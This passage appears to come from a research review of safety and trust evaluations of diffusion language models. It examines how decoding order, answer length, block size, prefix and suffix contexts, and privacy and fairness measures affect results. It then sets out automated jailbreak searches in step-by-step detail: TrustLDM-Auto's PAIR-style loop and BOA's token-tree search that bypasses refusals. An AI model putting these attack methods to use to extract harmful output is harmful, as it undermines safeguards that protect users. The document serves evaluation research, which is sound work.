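With no context, changing the decoding order made almost no difference. Every order averaged 2% or less on both sets of questions. The next table shows the AdvBench results with context, for all four models together and for Dream alone.

| Decoding order | Short suffix, four models | Short suffix, Dream | Prefix and short suffix, four models | Prefix and short suffix, Dream |
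|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41% | 6% | 63% | 32% |
| Left-to-right | 40% | 14% | 90% | 98% |
| Right-to-left | 54% | 36% | 69% | 52% |
| Lowest entropy | 41% | 6% | 81% | 76% |
| Highest confidence | 37% | 4% | 75% | 50% |
| Largest margin | 35% | 2% | 76% | 52% |

Right-to-left is the least safe order with a short suffix alone, but adding a prefix makes left-to-right the least safe. The change with a prefix is likely because a left-to-right decoder starts by continuing the affirmative prefix, so a refusal would have to contradict the words directly before it.

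Most of the variation comes from Dream. With a prefix and a short suffix, LLaDA's rates stay between 86% and 96% across all orders, while Dream's range from 32% to 98%. The 98% rate fits the earlier evidence that Dream relies heavily on the beginning of an answer, and its rate on JailbreakBench is similar, at 97%.

The evidence against right-to-left is weaker. On JailbreakBench, its average with a short suffix is 50%, five points above left-to-right, and on Dream the two orders are nearly equal (35% and 36%). A rate near 50% on 50 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Comparisons between orders are somewhat more precise because every order is tested on the same questions, but small gaps are still weak evidence of a real difference.

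Mo and colleagues suggest that right-to-left decoding does badly because it starts from the suffix side, but this is only partly true in their set-up. The decoder finishes each block of 64 tokens before moving right, so it writes its first token at position 64, with 192 masked positions between that token and the suffix. If closeness to the suffix were the cause, larger blocks should strengthen the effect. Doubling the block size to 128 raised LLaDA's right-to-left rate with a short suffix from 82% to 92% on AdvBench, but the rate fell from 78% to 76% on JailbreakBench.

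Decoding from left to right does not protect a diffusion model from a suffix either. Yu and colleagues point out that the model still predicts every position from the text on both sides, and the reading order only determines which position it keeps. With a short suffix, LLaDA's left-to-right rate on AdvBench was 66%.

An evaluator who tests one setting at a time would miss much of this. Let c₀ be no context, c₁ a prefix with a short suffix, o₀ the highest-confidence order and o₁ left-to-right. The interaction is the part of the combined effect that the two separate effects do not predict:

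I = HR(c₁, o₁) − HR(c₁, o₀) − HR(c₀, o₁) + HR(c₀, o₀)

For Dream on AdvBench, this is 98 − 50 − 0 + 0 = 48 points. Suppose the evaluator first tries all six orders without context. Dream scores 0% every time, so the evaluator might reasonably stop varying the order and test contexts only under highest confidence. The short suffix with a prefix then gives 50%, and the evaluator has no indication from these results that another order would give 98%.

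### Longer answers and larger blocks

Mo and colleagues varied length and block size on LLaDA. The table shows harmful rates on JailbreakBench.

| Decoding order | Short suffix, 128 tokens | Short suffix, 256 | Short suffix, 512 | Short suffix, 1,024 | No context, 256 | No context, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 74% | 86% | 67% | 0% | 19% |
| Left-to-right | 51% | 67% | 62% | 12% | 2% | 5% |
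| Right-to-left | 56% | 78% | 41% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Lowest entropy | 51% | 75% | 77% | 39% | 1% | 17% |
| Highest confidence | 52% | 71% | 79% | 57% | 2% | 22% |
| Largest margin | 51% | 70% | 76% | 68% | 1% | 19% |

Length is the only setting in the grid that weakens refusals without any added text. Averaged over the orders, the rate with no context rises from about 1% at 256 tokens to 14% at 1,024. Some orders are riskier than this average, with highest confidence reaching 22%. Mo and colleagues think that a longer answer has more chances to drift into unsafe content.

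The ranking of the orders also changes with length. Right-to-left has the highest rate at 128 and 256 tokens but the lowest at 512, where the random order has the highest. Going from 256 to 512 tokens raises the rate by 8 points under highest confidence and lowers it by 37 points under right-to-left. The same reversal occurs on AdvBench. At 1,024 tokens, rates with context fall for every order, which Mo and colleagues attribute mainly to broken text.

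The effect of the cautionary suffix depends even more on answer length. On AdvBench, LLaDA's average harmful rate with this suffix is 7% at 128 tokens, 36% at 256 and 58% at 512, so a team that tested only short answers would have judged the suffix nearly harmless.

Part of this may be an effect of decoding speed rather than answer length. If the number of steps stayed at 256 for longer answers, the decoder filled two positions per step at length 512 and four at 1,024, which made the answers somewhat less coherent.

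Block size has little effect on average. With a short suffix, LLaDA's AdvBench rate goes from 72% with blocks of 16 to 75% with blocks of 128. But with the random order, the rate falls from 80% to 60% over that range, and from 75% to 62% on JailbreakBench, while with other orders it rises or stays the same.

The block-size test also provides an accidental measure of noise. When a decoder writes strictly left to right, one token per step, block boundaries make no difference, so the four left-to-right runs should be identical at temperature 0. But their reported rates differ by up to four points on AdvBench and three on JailbreakBench. Numerical differences or an inconsistent judge could be responsible. Gaps of that size between two configurations shouldn't count as findings.

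Mo and colleagues ran only part of the full grid of 576 combinations. They varied the length with the block size fixed at 64, and varied the block size with the length fixed at 256 tokens, which covers 252 combinations for LLaDA. They ran 36 combinations for each of the other three models. Their results therefore can't show whether length and block size interact, or whether length affects Dream as it affects LLaDA.

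### How many different orders a grid of six contains

Several of the six rules may fill in an answer's tokens in nearly the same order. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) recorded the order in which LLaDA-2.1-mini filled positions when it continued passages of web text, one token at a time in blocks of 32. In the first block, excluding end-of-text tokens, the rank correlation with left-to-right order was 0.89 under highest confidence and 0.81 under largest margin, where 1 would mean the same order. Yao's explanation is that the position right after the known text is usually the easiest to predict, so a confidence rule tends to start there and work rightward.

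Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar tendency in LLaDA2-flash, a model with 100 billion parameters. They used Kendall's τ, which compares all pairs of tokens in a text of n tokens:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs the decoder completed in reading order, and D is the number it completed in reverse. Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 for mathematics, reasoning and code, so the decoder reversed at most one pair in ten. τ was lower for language understanding and agent tasks.

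The confidence rules still differ from left-to-right decoding in a way that could matter for refusals. They often fill the end of the answer with end-of-text tokens before writing the middle, which sets the answer's length very early. In one of Yao's examples, the decoder wrote three tokens of the answer, then filled a long stretch at the end with end-of-text tokens before returning to the rest.

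The TrustLDM results allow a rough check on how much the overlap matters for safety. The table below gives the average absolute difference in harmful rate, in percentage points, between each order and the highest-confidence order. The averages are over the six contexts and both sets of questions.

| Order compared with highest confidence | Three LLaDA models | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 2.5 | 2.3 |
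| Lowest entropy | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Left-to-right | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Random | 5.2 | 15.3 |
| Right-to-left | 8.4 | 12.4 |

On the LLaDA models, the rates for the three certainty-based rules and left-to-right differ by about as much as the noise in the benchmark. The grid of six orders therefore contains about three distinct ones, and two thirds of the runs go to the four near-duplicates. On Dream, left-to-right clearly differs from the certainty-based rules, so there are about four distinct orders.

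This count is only approximate. Two orders can have the same harmful rate but fail on different questions, so a search can gain from trying both. Yao's passages also had no suffix. A suffix puts known text to the right of the last block, and a confidence rule might start from that end. When orders do differ, the model gives the same text different probabilities. Yao scored fixed texts under several orders, including some chosen with knowledge of the text, and the average log-probability per token varied by up to 0.49, a factor of about 1.6 in probability per token. If the model's predictions were consistent, every order would give a text the same total probability.

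A small grid with left-to-right, right-to-left, random and one certainty rule would therefore cover most of what the six orders cover. Researchers could use the saved runs to test other lengths, because changing the length affected LLaDA's results much more than switching between confidence and margin did.

### What the privacy and fairness scores measure

Mo and colleagues ran the same kind of grid for privacy and fairness. In each of the 500 privacy examples, the model plays a database manager whose instructions list several people's personal details, such as phone numbers, and an outsider asks for one of these details. The leakage rate is the share of responses that contain the exact detail.

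The fairness test uses 200 profiles from the Adult dataset of census records, with equal numbers of men and women. The model has to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score is the equalized odds difference, the largest gap in accuracy between men and women who have the same true income label y:

EOD = max over y of | P(correct | y, man) − P(correct | y, woman) |

Both scores run from 0% to 100%, and lower is better.

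| Model | Leakage, no context | Leakage, short suffix | Leakage, prefix and short suffix | EOD, no context | EOD, short suffix | EOD, prefix and short suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 51.5% | 75.7% | 94.0% | 12.2% | 92.9% | 98.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 54.6% | 76.4% | 95.4% | 14.0% | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 40.7% | 76.5% | 95.8% | 12.0% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Dream | 30.8% | 35.8% | 95.8% | 33.1% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

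Leakage is already high without added context, so here the context can't be undoing a reliable refusal. In the published example, the instructions identify the person asking as a third party but do not call the numbers confidential. The request comes from a sports coach who wants to reach a player, so a model may disclose the number because it treats the request as legitimate. The rise in leakage from 52% to 94% on LLaDA still shows that the context has a strong effect, but the starting level is weaker evidence about safety because it depends on how the model interprets an unclear rule.

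Another weakness of the exact-match rule is that it counts a garbled phone number as no leak. With a short suffix, Dream leaked the number in 69.8% of cases when decoding from left to right but only 3.0% from right to left, the reverse of its ranking on the AdvBench questions. Mo and colleagues attribute the low right-to-left rate to poor text. Their privacy results by length also appear to contain a copying error, because the figures for the entropy, confidence and margin rules at 512 tokens match those at 256 to three decimal places in all four arrangements without a prefix.

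The fairness contexts assert that women earn more than men, and the benchmark then counts predictions that agree as unfair. A model that answered "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man would have an EOD of 100% and, if half of each sex earned more than $50,000, an accuracy of 50%. The models very nearly did this, and their accuracy fell from 61–66% with no context to 50–52% with the biased ones. They filled in the answer that fit the surrounding text, which is what fill-in-the-gap models learn to do. Repeating the test with a claim about an arbitrary trait, such as eye colour, would show whether gender affects the result.

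Mo and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.863 between EOD and accuracy, and take it as a sign that fairness and capability are compatible goals. But any context that makes a model follow the gender rule automatically raises EOD and lowers accuracy, so we can learn little about the models themselves from the correlation.

Even the scores without context are hard to interpret. Most EOD values are multiples of 2%, as one would expect with 50 people in each of the four groups. With groups that small, a model with 60% accuracy in every group would score about 11% on average by chance, because the measure takes the larger of two noisy gaps. The LLaDA models' scores of 12% to 14% are therefore compatible with no bias. Dream's 33% is too high to be explained by chance, and Mo and colleagues attribute it to a tendency to predict high incomes for men.

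### Later tests and newer models

Safety tests from the autumn of 2026 still mostly used LLaDA and Dream. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports on 10,100 prompts, all run with the highest-confidence order, temperature 0 and a length of 128 tokens. Testing at only one length can miss much higher harmful rates at other lengths. In the TrustLDM grid, LLaDA's harmful rate on AdvBench with the cautionary suffix and the same order was 8% at 128 tokens and 64% at 512.

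Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) used each model's standard configuration in *Beyond the Prompt*. Direct harmful requests succeeded 13.9% of the time on LLaDA, 11.7% on LLaDA 1.5 and never on Dream. An attack that places fixed text between masked gaps succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on all three, which supports the finding that context matters most. For the two LLaDA models, the success rates for direct requests are several times those in TrustLDM, but the prompts and the judge also differ, so the settings may not be the reason.

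The suffix results may not hold for the newest open models. The original LLaDA uses the whole text to predict each token, but in LLaDA-2.1, according to Yao, a token depends only on its own block and earlier ones. A suffix in a later block therefore cannot influence the answer before it, although a prefix still can. Decoding order can also vary less. Zhong and colleagues note that most practical systems now write block by block, and that OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion performs best with blocks of four tokens, which means a token can be at most three positions out of order. Order may still matter in many recent models, however, because they started from autoregressive weights, as did Dream, the model on which order mattered most.

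Mo and colleagues did find the context effect in a newer commercial model, Inception Labs' Mercury Edit 2 (2026), whose API lets customers fill gaps in text. With no context, the model gave no harmful answers on AdvBench or JailbreakBench and leaked private details in 5.4% of cases. With a prefix and a long suffix, it gave harmful answers to 70% of AdvBench questions and 74% of JailbreakBench questions, and leaked private details in 72% of cases.

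## How an automatic search over settings works

A fixed grid tests every model with the same few contexts, so a developer could train a model to resist those contexts while remaining vulnerable to others. To prevent this, Mo and colleagues built TrustLDM-Auto, a search that writes new contexts for each harmful request and tries them under several decoding orders and answer lengths. It found a harmful response to at least 98% of the requests on each of the four open models. But on three of them, a single well-chosen fixed configuration had already done almost as well. The experiments also do not show how much the choice of decoding settings contributed.

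### One round of the search

TrustLDM-Auto adapts PAIR, a method that Patrick Chao and colleagues designed for autoregressive models. In PAIR, one language model rewrites a harmful prompt, another scores the response, and the loop repeats. PAIR had worked poorly on diffusion models, so Mo and colleagues kept the user's request fixed and made the loop rewrite only the text before and after the gap.

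The search uses two models besides the one under test. The attack model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, proposes the contexts. It is told not to supply the harmful details, since the test is whether the target model will. The judge, Qwen3-Plus, scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 10 (a complete and detailed harmful one). A harmful answer of poor quality scores in the middle, and one that opens with a refusal loses points. These scores guide the attack model better than a yes-or-no judgment, which would label a 2 and a 5 both as failures.

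The search starts with three lengths (128, 256 and 512 tokens) and all six decoding orders. Mo and colleagues left out 1,024 tokens because the text often broke down at that length. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The attack model reads the best pair of contexts so far, with its score, and writes a revised pair.
2. The target model fills the gap once for every remaining combination of length and order, using only a small number of decoding steps, n₁.
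3. The judge scores these drafts, and the search keeps the K best combinations.
4. The target model answers again under those K combinations with many more steps, and the judge scores the new answers.
5. The search adds the new answers and scores to a priority queue, a list that always returns its highest-scoring entry first.
6. If a score passes the threshold, the search stops. Otherwise it drops some lengths and orders and begins the next round.

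Mo and colleagues set a limit of 20 rounds. Their paper does not give n₁, K or the threshold, so anyone repeating the experiment has to look for them in the released code. The search is greedy because every round builds on the highest-scoring attempt. A context that scores low at first may never be revised, even if revision would improve it considerably.

### Narrowing the choices

Late in a search, Mo and colleagues noticed, the same lengths and orders tend to keep winning. TrustLDM-Auto therefore tests fewer of them as it goes on. If G₀ and O₀ are the initial sets of lengths and orders, the numbers left in round t are

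|G_t| = ⌈(1 − t/T_max) × |G₀|⌉ and |O_t| = ⌈(1 − t/T_max) × |O₀|⌉

where T_max is the limit on rounds and the brackets mean rounding up. In round 10 of 20, half of three lengths rounds up to 2 and half of six orders is 3, which leaves 6 combinations.

| Rounds | Lengths | Orders | Combinations per round | First-pass drafts so far | Drafts without narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 54 | 54 |
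| 4–6 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 99 | 108 |
| 7–9 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 123 | 162 |
| 10–13 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 147 | 234 |
| 14–16 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 153 | 288 |
| 17–19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 156 | 342 |

The formula leaves nothing to test in round 20, so a full run has 19 rounds and produces 156 low-compute drafts instead of 342. Nearly all of the saving comes in the later rounds. A search that succeeds within three rounds saves no drafts, and one that succeeds in the sixth saves 8%.

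The search ranks lengths and orders separately by their average scores, so it can drop the most dangerous combination. For example, in LLaDA's fixed-grid results on AdvBench with a short suffix, largest margin at 512 tokens had the highest harmful rate (90%) of the 18 combinations that TrustLDM-Auto starts with. But the margin order had lower rates at shorter lengths, and its average of 69% was below those of lowest entropy (75%), highest confidence (73%) and random order (71%), so a rule that keeps the three highest-scoring orders would discard it. The loss would be small in this case, since entropy and confidence both reached 88% at 512 tokens, but it could be large for a model with only one dangerous combination.

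### What the search found

For each model, the table compares the discovery rate of the search with the highest harmful rate that any single fixed configuration produced. The "fixed" columns take that rate from the 36 configurations that Mo and colleagues ran on all four models, with the configuration chosen after the results were known.

| Model | AdvBench, fixed | AdvBench, search | JailbreakBench, fixed | JailbreakBench, search | Privacy leaks, fixed | Privacy leaks, search |
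|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 96% | 100% | 94% | 98% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 96% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 72% | 100% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Dream | 98% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 99.1% | 97.6% |

On LLaDA-MoE, the search found harmful answers to 14 more of the 50 AdvBench requests than any single fixed configuration did. On Dream, it did no better on AdvBench than left-to-right decoding with a fixed prefix and suffix, which used one attempt per request.

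On privacy, the search did slightly worse than the best fixed configuration on every model. A search that covered all the fixed configurations could not do worse, so TrustLDM-Auto evidently missed some leaks that simple fixed contexts expose. The search is therefore not exhaustive, though near-perfect rates can make it look that way. The attack model may have written weaker contexts for the missed cases, or the low-compute first pass may have discarded settings that would have worked.

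The fairness score, an equalized odds difference of 100% on all four models, is no better evidence of bias than the scores with fixed contexts. The judge gives a high score when the model predicts a high income for a woman or a low income for a man, so a search that always succeeds necessarily produces a difference of 100%.

### What the ablation shows

Mo and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They compared a plain version of the search, a version with the two-pass decoding, and the full version, which also narrows the choices. The times are averages per successful attack on AdvBench requests.

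| | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | LLaDA-MoE | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, plain | 1,271 s | 1,368 s | 4,039 s | 1,250 s |
| Time, two passes | 157 s | 165 s | 319 s | 134 s |
| Time, two passes and narrowing | 119 s | 121 s | 246 s | 111 s |
| Discovery rate, plain | 98% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Discovery rate, two passes | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Discovery rate, two passes and narrowing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

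The two passes mainly save time. The plain version succeeded on 193 of 200 attempts (50 requests on each of four models), and the full version on 199. Differences of one to three requests per model could easily come from random variation in what the attack model wrote.

A simple cost model shows where the time goes. Suppose the plain version decodes all m combinations at full quality, with n₂ steps each. The two-pass version decodes m drafts with n₁ steps and then K answers with n₂ steps, so it is faster by a factor of

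m n₂ / (m n₁ + K n₂) = 1 / (n₁/n₂ + K/m)

With 18 combinations, 16 steps for a draft and 256 for a full answer, the factor is 8.5 for K = 1 and 4.4 for K = 3. The measured factors range from 8.1 on LLaDA to 12.7 on LLaDA-MoE. With K = 2 the formula gives at most 9, so Mo and colleagues probably kept one combination per round, unless the two-pass searches also needed fewer rounds. The first pass doesn't reduce the amount of judging, because the judge has to score every draft as well as the K full answers.

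Narrowing the choices cut the time by a further 17% to 27%. On LLaDA the cut was 24%, and a search has to last nine rounds for narrowing to save that share of its drafts. Either many searches ran that long, a few very long ones dominated the average, or narrowing helped the search succeed sooner.

None of this isolates the effect of the decoding settings, because in all three versions the contexts change from round to round along with the lengths and orders. A success could come from either the contexts or the settings. No test in the appendices separates the two effects. The tests there vary order, block size and length, but only with the fixed contexts.

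The settings alone can't explain a discovery rate of 100%. In the fixed tests with no context, the 18 combinations of settings gave harmful rates between 0% and 12% for LLaDA on AdvBench. A search over just these combinations would have a discovery rate of at least 12%, the rate of the best combination, and at most 68%, the sum of all 18 rates. It would reach 68% only if no request drew a harmful response under more than one combination. It is unclear whether the settings help much once the contexts are good, especially for LLaDA-MoE, where the search gained most and where Mo and colleagues did not vary the length in the fixed tests.

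A direct test would compare three searches, each using the same number of judged answers. The first would rewrite the contexts under default settings, the second would vary the settings with fixed contexts, and the third would do both.

### The test on a commercial model

On Mercury Edit 2, the search found harmful answers to 94% of AdvBench requests and 83% of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 70% and 74% with fixed contexts. The rate of privacy leaks rose from 72% to 98%. Commercial developers can therefore expect outsiders with access to a gap-filling interface to find failures that fixed contexts miss.

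The model's harmful rate of zero without added context is harder to interpret. Hasanaliyev and Shuttleworth's *Introducing Mercury Edit 2* describes a model that predicts a programmer's next code edit. Inception Labs trained it on examples of edits and then on records of which suggestions users accepted or rejected. The announcement mentions no safety training. A model like this may give no harmful answers to plain questions because it doesn't answer questions, and judges normally label irrelevant text as harmless. Mo and colleagues treat the zero as a sign of trustworthiness, but they would need to check that the model refused.

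The role of the decoding settings is also uncertain. Mo and colleagues report using the same search settings as for the open models, but they do not explain how they changed the decoding order through a commercial interface, and the announcement does not mention such a control. If customers cannot set the order, new contexts and repeated attempts account for most of the rise from 70% to 94%.

Generating 156 draft answers of 512 tokens each costs about six cents at the listed price of $0.75 per million output tokens.

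### Other ways to search

To find decoding settings that make a model unsafe, evaluators can adapt the methods that machine learning researchers have long used to find good hyperparameters, which are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate. Evaluators reverse the goal, so the search looks for bad configurations.

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
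| Grid search | The listed values include dangerous ones | Every combination of values | Values between the grid points |
| Random search | Dangerous configurations are fairly common | Any number of runs | Rare combinations |
| Successive halving | Cheap tests rank configurations as full tests would | Many cheap runs, few full ones | Configurations that look safe in the cheap test |
| Bayesian optimisation | Similar configurations behave similarly | Few full runs, mostly one after another | Isolated failures in a region that looks safe |

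The first pass of each TrustLDM-Auto round is a small grid search, since it covers every remaining combination of settings. This is reasonable with 18 combinations, but the number of runs multiplies with each added setting. Including four block sizes and five temperatures would bring it to 360 per round. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) adds that a grid must be planned in advance and is awkward to refine later, while an evaluator can extend a random search at any time.

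Random search draws each configuration independently. If a share p of configurations is dangerous, the chance that n draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, 59 draws give a 95% chance of finding one. The formula does not include the number of settings, which helps when only a few of them matter. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example in which three important settings must each fall in the correct half of their range. One draw in eight then succeeds, so 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success, however many unimportant settings there are.

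Random search also tries more values of each setting than a grid does. With six settings and 64 runs, a grid can test only two values of each, while random search tests 64 values of a continuous setting such as temperature. This advantage disappears for decoding order, which has only a few values.

In LLaDA's fixed-grid results with a short suffix, for example, four of the 18 combinations had harmful rates of 86% to 90% on AdvBench. An evaluator who tested six combinations at random, a third of the full grid, would have an 84% chance of including at least one of those four.

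However, random draws can leave gaps. Eight random draws cover all eight combinations of three two-valued settings only 0.24% of the time. (The 2024 survey gives 3/32, which is the value for two settings.) Latin hypercube sampling reduces the problem by dividing each setting's range into as many parts as there are draws and placing exactly one draw in each part.

Successive halving gives each configuration a small budget at first. In the version that *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied to hyperparameters, the search divides a budget equally among the candidates, discards the worst half, and repeats until one remains. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates a variant that keeps the best third and triples each survivor's budget every round, going from 81 candidates to 27, 9, 3 and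 1. Each of the five rounds uses 81 units, for a total of 405, while testing every candidate with the final budget would use 6,561.

TrustLDM-Auto's two passes are a short form of successive halving, with decoding steps as the budget. An evaluator looking for the configuration with the highest harmful rate could use the number of requests as the budget instead, testing 18 configurations on 5 requests each, the best six on 10 more, and the best two on another 35. This takes 220 full-quality answers, compared with 900 for testing all 18 configurations on 50 requests. The early rankings would be noisy. If two configurations have true harmful rates of 60% and 40%, and the results are independent, the safer one will look worse about one time in eight after 10 requests. But the errors would not consistently favor any configuration, because every answer comes from the real configuration.

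Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results of earlier runs and uses it to choose the next configuration to test. For each untested configuration c, the surrogate gives a predicted result μ(c) and the uncertainty σ(c) of that prediction. A common rule is to test the configuration with the largest μ(c) + βσ(c), where β is the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose configuration A has a predicted harmful rate of 60% with an uncertainty of 5 points, and B has 45% with an uncertainty of 20 points. The search tests A if β = 0.5 (62.5 against 55) and B if β = 2 (85 against 70).

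But in safety testing, researchers have used such surrogates to choose inputs rather than decoding settings. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) selected test cases from a fixed pool and found more failures, and more varied ones, than methods that ignore past results. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained its surrogate on other models' past results and needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a model's average score within one percentage point.

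That saving depends on past models being similar to the new one. ProEval gives no estimate when it finds fewer than three similar models, which could happen often with diffusion models. LLaDA's results might predict those of LLaDA 1.5, but they would predict Dream's poorly, since decoding order matters much more in Dream. A surrogate would hardly be worth the effort for only 18 combinations. It would help more in a search that also varied temperature, the number of steps and other settings with many possible values.

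### When a cheap first pass discards the worst setting

Successive halving depends on candidates ranking similarly in reduced and full tests. According to the 2024 survey, if the smallest budget is too small, the search may throw out candidates that would have won at full budget. In training, a run that stops after two epochs has done the same work as the first two epochs of a longer run. But a diffusion decoder with fewer steps fills more positions at once and can write a different answer from the start.

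A first pass with few steps can hide the effect of decoding order. For example, a 512-token answer in blocks of 64 has eight blocks. If the first pass has eight steps, the decoder fills each block in a single step, and all six orders produce the same draft at temperature 0. The judge's scores then can't be used to identify the most dangerous order. A 128-token answer has only two blocks, so the same eight steps allow four per block, and the orders can produce different drafts.

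Using few steps also puts long answers at a disadvantage. Mo and colleagues describe using the same n₁ for all lengths. With 16 steps, the decoder fills 8 tokens at a time in a 128-token answer and 32 in a 512-token answer. The longer draft will probably be less coherent, and the judge gives incoherent text a low score. LLaDA was often least safe at 512 tokens in the fixed tests, so the first pass may favour short answers when long ones are more dangerous.

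A short run also changes how refusals develop. Wang and colleagues found that the early steps matter most for a refusal, and in a short run the decoder keeps many more tokens at each of these steps. A short run can therefore end in a refusal when a full run would not, or the reverse.

If a draft looks harmful but the full answer is safe, the second pass corrects the mistake with one extra run. The search misses a harmful answer when its draft looks safe, because it doesn't generate the full answer in that round. It tries the same combination again with the next contexts, but if the averages used for narrowing include draft scores, repeated low scores can permanently remove that combination's length or order.

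TrustLDM-Auto's high discovery rates do not rule out this problem, because so many combinations work on the four open models that the search can discard the worst one and still succeed with another. A model that fails under only one combination would be a much harder test, and developers of a well-defended model would want to know about that kind of failure.

An evaluator could check the first pass by running all 18 combinations at full quality on a small sample of requests and comparing the two rankings. *Hyperband* (2016) describes a more general safeguard, which is to run successive halving several times with different starting budgets, including one run that gives every candidate the full budget from the start. A version for decoding settings that uses less compute would send one or two randomly chosen combinations to the second pass in every round, regardless of their draft scores.

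### Searching while the answer takes shape

TrustLDM-Auto chooses one of six decoding orders for a whole answer. A finer-grained search could change both the order and the tokens during decoding. Shen, Feng and colleagues built such a method, Order-Token Search, to make answers more accurate (*Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search*, 2026).

The search keeps several partly finished answers at once. For each block, it extends every partial answer in several ways, varying which positions it fills first and which tokens it puts there. It then masks the new block again, measures the probability the model assigns to those tokens given the rest of the answer, and keeps the highest-scoring candidates. Branching only once per block limits the computation. A 256-token answer in blocks of 32 has eight branching points, compared with 256 if the search branched at every step.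 The search raised accuracy by 3.1 to 7.9 percentage points over the usual highest-confidence order on four tests of mathematics and programming.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often at least one of k sampled answers is correct, the counterpart of a discovery rate. Highest-confidence decoding often did best with a single answer but gained little from more attempts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, random and left-to-right decoding solved about 80% within 256 attempts, while highest-confidence decoding solved only about 40%. If harmful answers behave similarly, a decoding order with a low harmful rate could still have a high discovery rate, because its attempts differ more.

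A safety evaluator could not use the method unchanged. The method keeps the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, and after safety training those will often be refusals. The search would need a judge that can score unfinished answers, and would have to call it for every candidate at every block.

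## Searching the possible answers within one setting

A greedy decoder gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so one answer is enough to test it. Random sampling can give a different answer each time. Top-k sampling with k = 10 chooses each token from 10 candidates, so a single configuration allows up to 10²⁰ different 20-token answers, and an evaluator who sees one refusal learns little about the others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request.

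Lin and colleagues therefore keep the configuration fixed and search the answers it allows. Their program, BOA, works on autoregressive models and needs the model's token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models and developers testing their own models.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

An oracle, in this sense, is a procedure that answers a yes-or-no question. Lin and colleagues define the jailbreak oracle problem by five items, ⟨M, D, p, J, τ⟩: a model M, a decoding strategy D, a prompt p, a judge J and a likelihood threshold τ. The question is whether there is any answer r for which

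Pr_D(r | M, p) ≥ τ(|r|) and J(p, r) = 1

where |r| is the answer's length in tokens and J = 1 means that the judge labels it harmful.

The threshold has to depend on length because every further token lowers an answer's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 12% after 20 tokens and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 200. A fixed threshold would exclude nearly all long answers or admit nearly all short ones. Lin and colleagues instead compare each harmful answer with a typical answer of the same length:

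L_n = E[Pr_D(r_{1:n} | M, p)] and τ(n) = ε × L_n

Here r is an answer drawn at random under the configuration, r_{1:n} is its first n tokens, and the evaluator chooses ε. With ε = 1, a harmful answer must be at least as probable as a typical one, while ε = 10⁻⁴ allows it to be up to ten thousand times less probable.

L_n is "typical" only in a loose sense, because answers with higher probabilities are also drawn more often, which pulls L_n up. If a model gives one answer a probability of 10% and 900 others 0.1% each, nine draws in ten produce a 0.1% answer, but L_n is about 1.1%. Lin and colleagues estimated L_n from harmless prompts instead of the harmful prompt, so the threshold compares a harmful answer with an ordinary helpful one, not with the refusal the model would usually give.

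A search can end in three ways, which the paper calls Sat, Unsat and Timeout. It may find a harmful answer above the threshold and return it as evidence (Sat), exhaust the possibilities without finding one (Unsat), or run out of time (Timeout). Anyone can check a Sat result by reading the answer and recomputing its probability, but trusting an Unsat result requires trusting the whole search.

### How BOA searches

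BOA begins by sampling ten answers in the ordinary way. Some prompts draw harmful answers so easily that nothing more is needed.

If that fails, BOA starts a priority search. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token that the configuration allows, and it keeps a ranked list of unfinished answers. At each step, it takes the top answer from the list, extends it with each allowed token in turn, drops the extensions whose probability is below the threshold, scores the rest and adds them to the list.

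The score estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to become harmful. To compute it, BOA generates about ten trial continuations of up to 200 tokens, a judge model rates each from 1 to 10, and BOA averages the ratings. For the first 20 tokens of an answer, BOA chooses among the allowed tokens with equal probability. Safety training affects the opening most, so following the model's own probabilities there would mostly lead back to refusals. After that, BOA follows the model's probabilities to keep the text coherent. The search ends if a trial continuation is harmful.

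A lightweight filter recognises common refusal phrases and gives branches that contain them a very low score without running the judge. BOA keeps these branches because models sometimes refuse and then comply a few sentences later.

Most of the remaining engineering makes the search faster. With the refusal filter, batching and a cache of previously judged answers, BOA examined an average of 9,726 sequences per prompt, compared with 992 without them.

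### Discovery rates under default settings

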